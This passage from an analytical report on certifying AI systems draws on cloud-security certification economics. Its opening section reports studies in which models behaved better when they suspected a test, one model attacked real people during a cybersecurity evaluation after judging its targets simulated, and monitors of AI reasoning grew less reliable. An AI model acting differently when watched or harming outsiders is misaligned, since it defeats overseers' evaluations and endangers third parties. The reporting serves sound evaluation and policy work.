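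Other evidence suggests that suspecting a test sometimes changes what a model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) recounts how Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal signals to look for cases in which awareness of a test shaped a real choice. Anthropic found such cases in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema criticizes Anthropic for saying little about whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

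A small experiment suggests that a certificate would have to test whether a model behaves differently when it is told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt said the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The older Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. A certifier whose tests gave the same hint would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating by a factor of about five. That factor may not hold for other tests, because peralice did the work in a couple of days, used one obvious trap, and calls the results very tentative.

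Evaluators can also wrongly dismiss bad behaviour because the model seemed to think it was in a simulation. During a UK AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

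A certifier should give less weight to a pass if the model detected that it was being tested, but should count a failure either way.

A certifier could instead do what SOC 2 auditors do and examine records of ordinary use. For agents that work alone for hours, this depends on monitors, which are often other AI models that read an agent's actions and written reasoning. UK AISI had predicted in May that such oversight would become harder. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the December findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say that many of the properties monitors depend on are weakening, some faster than they had expected. If a model's written reasoning no longer shows why it acted, a certifier will find it harder to tell a safe agent from one that hasn't yet had a reason to misbehave.

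The summariser is an easier case. Every night, software could pick 50 of the day's summaries at random for a pharmacist to check against the original notes. The model could not detect which summaries would be checked, because all of them would be for real patients. After 60 days, the hospital would have 3,000 results from the version it uses, provided the vendor hadn't replaced the model.

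## Whether certification pays the seller, in cloud and in AI

Someone has to pay for certification, and a vendor will do it willingly if proof of safety wins enough extra business. Cloud companies have been buying proof of security for about two decades, so their experience is the best available guide to whether such proof wins enough business.

### What the documents cost

Accounting firms quote SOC 2 prices privately, and there seems to be no official or scholarly figure. Delve's $6,000 package is a poor guide because the audits were allegedly never done. A Type 2 report also takes months.

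ISO/IEC 27001 certification costs more than €50,000, according to 2018 research cited by Özmen, Heikkilä and Ojanen in *Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard*. It typically takes six to 18 months. The money goes on staff training, consultants and audit fees, and large or complicated companies pay more.

FedRAMP costs far more. The eight providers that gave GAO estimates reported an average of about $1.55 million. Part of this was for rebuilding products designed for private customers. Two providers had to change how they encrypted data, and four complained of having to duplicate functions such as vulnerability management in a separate federal version. Matt Goodrich, then FedRAMP's director, had earlier used data from only four providers to calculate a median of $2.25 million to get authorized and another $1 million a year for monitoring,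 according to ExecutiveGov's *Matt Goodrich Unveils FedRAMP Authorization Baseline Cost Analysis*. FedRAMP 20x is meant to be cheaper, but nobody seems to have published comparable figures for it.

### Break-even for a small software firm

Suppose a firm with 15 employees is considering its first SOC 2 report. The figures below are invented, and a real firm would use its own quotes.

| | First year | Each later year |
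|---|---|---|
| Auditor | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Compliance software and penetration test | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Staff time at $75 an hour | $45,000 (600 hours) | $15,000 (200 hours) |
| Total | $75,000 | $45,000 |

Each customer pays the firm $40,000 a year, which leaves $15,000 after hosting, support and selling costs. The firm therefore needs five extra contracts to cover the first year's costs. If customers stay for three years, each contract leaves $45,000, and four of them cover the three-year cost of $165,000.

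The firm should count only the contracts it would lose without the report. Suppose ten new customers, worth $450,000 in total, asked for one before signing, but seven would have accepted a completed questionnaire instead. Only three contracts, worth $135,000, depended on the report, though the sales team might credit it with all ten, and the firm is $30,000 worse off. Selling to larger customers changes the result, since a single hospital group that brings in $60,000 a year after costs would pay for the report by itself.

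The example also shows why an audit that checks nothing is tempting. Staff time is the largest cost in the first year, and a firm that buys such an audit can skip most of it. Three years of a $6,000 package would cost $18,000, less than half the value of one contract.

At Goodrich's prices, three years of FedRAMP would cost the same firm $5.25 million, so it would need 117 contracts of its usual size.

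### A premium or a price of entry

A certificate can benefit a seller in two ways. It might earn a premium, meaning that customers pay more for a safer service or choose it over a less safe one at the same price. That gives the seller a reason to keep improving. Or customers might refuse to deal with anyone who lacks the certificate. It is then a cost of entering the market, and the seller gains nothing by being safer than it requires.

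If ten firms like the one above share 50 contracts equally and none has a SOC 2 report, each has five contracts, worth $225,000 in total over three years. Then customers start to insist on a report, and five of the firms get one. Those five now have ten contracts each, and each keeps $285,000 after paying for the report. When the other five get reports too, every firm is back to five contracts and keeps only $60,000. No firm can give up its report, because it would lose all its customers. The sellers as a group are worse off than before, though customers may gain if the firms' security has improved.

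Buyers have a good reason to exclude uncertified sellers instead of asking them for a discount. In the invented market used earlier to estimate breach risk, once most suppliers had a certificate, the yearly chance of a breach was 3.4% at a certified supplier and 4.7% at an uncertified one. Özmen and colleagues quote IBM's 2024 estimate that a breach costs $4.88 million on average. At that cost, the extra 1.3 percentage points of risk would justify a discount of about $63,000 a year, which is more than the full price of a $40,000 contract. IBM surveyed organisations that had been breached, many of them probably large, so most customers would lose less. But even a tenth of that discount would take two-fifths of the small firm's margin.

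FedRAMP is the clearest example of a certification that sellers need to enter a market, because agencies are supposed to use only the services it has approved. FedScoop's *Agency FedRAMP usage increased but challenges persist, watchdog finds* reports industry complaints that the program's cost and slowness keep some companies out. Those that get in face less competition. ProPublica described even the "in process" listing for Microsoft's GCC High as free advertising, and reported that the final approval helped Microsoft expand a government business worth billions. The approval was valuable because agencies and contractors needed it, regardless of what FedRAMP's reviewers thought of the product.

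### What happens to share prices

Several researchers have used share prices to test whether certification pays. In an event study, they estimate how a company's shares would normally have moved with the market over the few days around its certification, and compare that with how the shares actually moved. If investors expect the certificate to bring in more than it costs, the shares should do better than the estimate.

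*The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* (Deane and colleagues, 2019) reports an average gain in market value of 0.72% over two days for 111 announcements of ISO/IEC 27001 certification. But *The stock market impact of information security investments* (Malliouris and Simpson, 2019) reports an average loss of 1.17% over six days for 74 certifications to the same standard. Özmen and colleagues describe two smaller studies, of 25 and 32 companies, that found no clear effect.

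The two larger studies measured different things. Deane and colleagues studied American companies that had publicised their certificates. Malliouris and Simpson found companies in more than 20 countries through an Australian and New Zealand directory and used the dates on their certificates. Investors may not have noticed a new entry in the directory, and more than three-quarters of the certificates belonged to subsidiaries. But companies choose what to announce and when, so announcements may tend to coincide with other good news.

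The smaller studies could easily have missed a real effect. If share prices varied as much as in Malliouris and Simpson's ISO/IEC 27001 sample, an average based on 25 companies would have a margin of error of about ±1.7 percentage points, more than twice the gain Deane and colleagues found.

Malliouris and Simpson also examined 145 Cyber Essentials certifications at large British companies, whose shares gained 1.06% on average. They suggest that investors cared about access to customers, since companies need Cyber Essentials to bid for some government contracts. Recruitment and defence companies, which often sell to the government, were common in the sample, which fits this explanation well. But the result is fragile. When the researchers limited the influence of extreme cases, the average gain fell to 0.30%, and only 54.5% of the certifications had a positive result. In one of their examples,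 shares in the outsourcing company Capita gained 4.1% when a subsidiary renewed its certificate, though it seems very unlikely that the renewal was the reason.

Results for ISO 9000, an older quality standard, are similar. *Meta-Standards and Order-Qualifiers* (McGuire, 2005) found no significant change in share prices across 204 newly certified companies, but a gain of 0.63% to 0.85% for the small ones. Small companies have more to gain from outside certification because fewer customers already know them.

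### What happens to sales and profits

For his doctoral thesis, Podrecca looked at what companies earned rather than at their share prices, which reflect what investors expect. He compared 143 listed American companies that obtained ISO/IEC 27001 certificates between 2005 and 2018 with uncertified companies of similar size and performance, mostly in the same industry. Each certified company had about seven matches.

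The typical certified company's return on assets (profit as a share of what it owns) improved by 1.55 percentage points more than that of its matches between two years before certification and two years after. The average was higher, at 4.08 points, because a few companies did extremely well. Most of the improvement came in the second year after certification.

The gain in sales came too early for the certificate to have caused it. Sales growth at the typical certified company pulled ahead by 4.5 percentage points in the year before certification, with no clear further gain afterwards. Podrecca suggests that some customers may have required the certificate before starting a relationship, and that it may have changed from a way to stand out into a condition of doing business. A company might also win a big customer first and then get certified because that customer insists. The certificate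 would then be a cost of serving that customer, although the company might have lost the customer without it.

Podrecca checked that the certified companies weren't already pulling ahead in the year before the comparison began, which makes the results more credible. But matching can't separate the effect of certification from that of a company-wide reorganisation carried out at the same time. An earlier paper, *Performance implications of ISO/IEC 27001 certification* (Podrecca, Culot and colleagues, 2021), also found better profits and productivity but no effect on sales.

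In the thesis, companies with more foreign sales also gained more, perhaps because foreign customers know less about them. The gain in return on assets shrank by about 0.8 percentage points for each year a company waited to get certified, as one would expect if a certificate is worth less once rivals have it.

Surveys of managers also suggest that firms get certified because customers ask. Özmen and colleagues summarise a survey of 125 certified German firms, in which technology firms cited customer demand and market access, while other firms mainly wanted to comply with the law. In another German survey, many firms that followed the standard without a certificate had no plans to get one, partly because no customer was pressing them. In Finland, Özmen and colleagues found that 35 of 97 large technology firms were certified, but only 18 had put the certificate on their website. A firm that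 expected the certificate to attract new customers would presumably display it, so the other 17 may just send it to customers who ask.

### What customers say they value

In *Cloud Service Certifications*, Lansing, Schneider and Sunyaev (2013) gave 53 consumers short lists of assurances a cloud certificate could provide and asked them to pick the most and least important in each. This method forces people to choose, whereas an ordinary survey lets them call everything important. Of ten possible assurances, privacy, security and availability ranked highest. Flexibility, financial stability and "process maturity", meaning how well the provider's procedures match good practice, ranked lowest.

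*Strategic signaling through cloud service certifications* (Lansing, Siegfried and colleagues, 2019), a larger study, asked 113 company representatives and 317 consumers about the same ten assurances. Both groups again gave the most weight to privacy, security and availability, though in different proportions. Companies cared more than consumers about matters such as fair contracts and legal compliance.

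This is awkward for management-system standards because an ISO/IEC 27001 or ISO/IEC 42001 certifier audits procedures, which the consumers in 2013 cared about least. Customers have to infer privacy and security from those procedures. But the rankings don't show what anyone would pay. In *Does Pain Result in Gain?*, Lansing and Sunyaev planned to test whether cloud certificates earn a higher price, but no measured premium seems to have followed.

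In an online-shop experiment described by Lansing, Schneider and Sunyaev, a seal made people more willing to buy only if they didn't know the product and the shop disclosed nothing about its practices. In another, involving expensive products, a shop's own claims backed by data and reasons increased trust more than an outsider's seal that offered only claims. If hospitals react the same way, the summariser's vendor might win more business by publishing its allergy tests than by displaying a certification logo.

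### Who asks for an AI certificate

Some large buyers now ask their suppliers for evidence about AI. Microsoft has rules for suppliers that handle its data or work with AI systems, and new suppliers can't start work until they comply, according to Microsoft's *SSPA*. Some have to pay for an independent assessment. According to Schellman, certain suppliers can instead show an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a SOC 2 Type 2 report with a clean opinion. Version 11 of the rules also accepted ISO/IEC 42001 for sensitive uses of AI, according to Drata's *Microsoft Supplier Security Privacy Assurance SSPA Program v11 Overview*. Microsoft has since published version 12, so the list of accepted certificates may have changed.

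Microsoft's rules create demand for certificates, but less than they appear to, because a supplier that can choose an assessment instead will pay for a certificate only if it is cheaper or if other customers want it too.

Most of the bigger claims come from companies that sell certification or the software for it. *Why ISO 42001 Is About to Become Table Stakes*, from the audit firm A-LIGN, predicts that the standard will be a normal requirement within two years, but admits that the market hasn't fully caught up. ISMS.online's *Geographic and sectoral influence of ISO 42001 uptake* says that roughly 70% of major buyers in technology, finance and healthcare require certification for any contract that relies heavily on AI. It cites a 2024 source but doesn't describe the sample. The figure is hard to believe because no major cloud provider had announced a certificate before November 2024, so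 buyers with that rule would have had almost nobody to buy from.

Another popular figure is that 83% of Fortune 500 purchasing teams plan to require "alignment" with ISO/IEC 42001 by 2027, which the blog post *The certificate you did not list* attributes to Gartner. Even if Gartner's survey found this, alignment doesn't always mean a certificate, as the post notes. A company can claim to be aligned without an outside audit.

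Asplund (2026), in *$300M/year SOC 2 for AI*, gives a better reason to expect growth. Once companies like Microsoft and Anthropic are certified, they may press their own suppliers to follow, as happened with SOC 2. Asplund, who writes for the investment research firm Sacra, estimates that the compliance-software company Vanta was earning $300 million a year by April 2026, up 69% in a year. This shows how large the market for security compliance has become, but it doesn't yet show that buyers insist on an AI certificate. Asplund also expects the EU AI Act to drive demand, but that argument is weaker because ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't give a product a presumption of conformity with the Act.

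Scharowski and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 members of the public and surveyed 302. A label raised people's trust in an AI system and their willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. Interviewees thought a label could ease worries about privacy more readily than worries about performance. Participants were responding to imagined situations, and none of them spent any money. A label that raises trust would also do so for a product that nobody had tested properly.

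### Harm to people outside the contract

Cloud certifications cover qualities that customers want for themselves. If a cloud provider loses a hospital's records, the hospital has to investigate, tell its patients and perhaps face lawsuits, so it has a reason to pay for a safer provider. If an AI model helps a stranger make a biological weapon, or an AI agent damages computer systems across a country, most of the victims will have no contract with the developer. Brundage and colleagues point out that outsiders bear the risks of advanced AI but have little ability to scrutinise it.

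Suppose 1,000 companies use the same AI agent, and each year there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that it does $10 billion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $1 million a year. A safeguard that costs $200,000 a year would prevent half of that, or $500,000. But each customer would pay an extra $200 a year and get almost nothing for it. A rival that leaves out the safeguard can charge $200 less, and customers that consider only their own interests will switch.

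Buyers will therefore tend to pay for accurate answers and data protection before they pay to prevent a catastrophe. None of the ten assurances that Lansing and colleagues tested concerned harm to third parties.

The two kinds of safety overlap. A business doesn't want an agent that ignores its instructions, because the agent might delete the company's files or break into a supplier's systems, which the company would then have to explain. So customers will pay for some control over their own agents. They have much less reason to pay for a filter that stops some other customer from designing a pathogen. And when a developer uses a model only internally, there are no customers to pay for either kind of safety.

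### Making the seller or buyer bear the cost

A data breach also hurts people who didn't choose the cloud provider, such as the patients whose records leak. Hospitals care about breaches partly because of the law. In the European Union, for example, organisations in critical sectors such as health have to manage the risks to their systems and report serious incidents. Regulation therefore creates some of the demand for security certificates, and governments could create demand for AI safety in a similar way.

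Liability would be the most direct method. If victims could recover the full $1 million of expected damage from the developer in the example, the $200,000 safeguard would pay for itself. But a small developer facing a $10 billion claim would go bankrupt and leave most of the loss with the victims. Victims would also have to prove which model caused the harm. And if courts accepted a certificate as proof of care, developers would look for the cheapest one that qualified.

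Insurance can help when a company might not be able to pay. An insurer such as AIUC might charge less to cover a well-tested product, which would financially reward the seller for safety. However, insurers have asked governments to decide whether policies may exclude AI risks. Brundage and colleagues want these decisions made quickly, and suggest that governments buy only from leading AI developers that have explicit cover. Because policies cap payouts, insurance is also a weak incentive to prevent a $10 billion disaster.

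Reputation is probably the weakest of these incentives to prevent rare disasters. Malliouris and Simpson cite many studies in which share prices fell after a security breach, but also some evidence that the damage doesn't last. A developer may also expect the public to blame the whole industry for one company's accident, in which case careful companies would suffer too. Reputation should work better against frequent, visible failures, because customers can use them to compare companies.

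### Government purchasing and law

A government buys on behalf of the public, which includes the people an AI disaster would hurt. Brundage and colleagues recommend that it refuse to buy from any developer that hasn't had a proper outside audit, with particularly strong requirements in areas such as health and defence. Cyber Essentials and FedRAMP show that companies will get certified to keep government customers. But a purchasing rule only affects companies that want the government's business. Officials also have to be willing to go without a product that fails, and FedRAMP wasn't willing to go without GCC High.

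A law can apply to every developer, including those whose customers don't care about safety. In early December 2026 several such bills were before the US Congress or in draft, and none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes two that would go much further than a voluntary certificate. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, the liability missing from the example above.

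Under the MONITOR Act, a developer couldn't release an advanced model in the United States without approval, whether or not safety testing wins customers. This would solve the problem of the $200 discount, since a rival couldn't undercut a careful company by skipping a required safeguard. But developers would have little reason to do more than the regulator demands, so safety would depend heavily on the threshold, and nobody yet knows how to set one for the worst risks. The regulator would also face heavy pressure to approve a model that a company had spent a fortune to train, though it could at least decide before customers came to depend on the model.

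The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would avoid the auditee-pays problem if the government chose and paid them. They could also examine models that a company uses only internally, which customers' demand for certificates wouldn't cover. Unlike approval alone, the liability rule would give companies a reason to remove dangers that the evaluators missed.

Laws like these could make voluntary certificates more or less valuable. Mirtsch, Pohlisch and Blind (2026), in *Certification as a compensation mechanism for weak regulation?*, studied the spread of ISO/IEC 27001 across 128 countries and concluded that companies may use the certificate as a signal especially where regulation is less strict. If AI follows the same pattern, a strict law would make a certificate less valuable as a signal, unless regulators accepted it as part of their evidence. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act this month, most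 of its measures would not apply until the middle of 2028, because they would start 18 months after passage.
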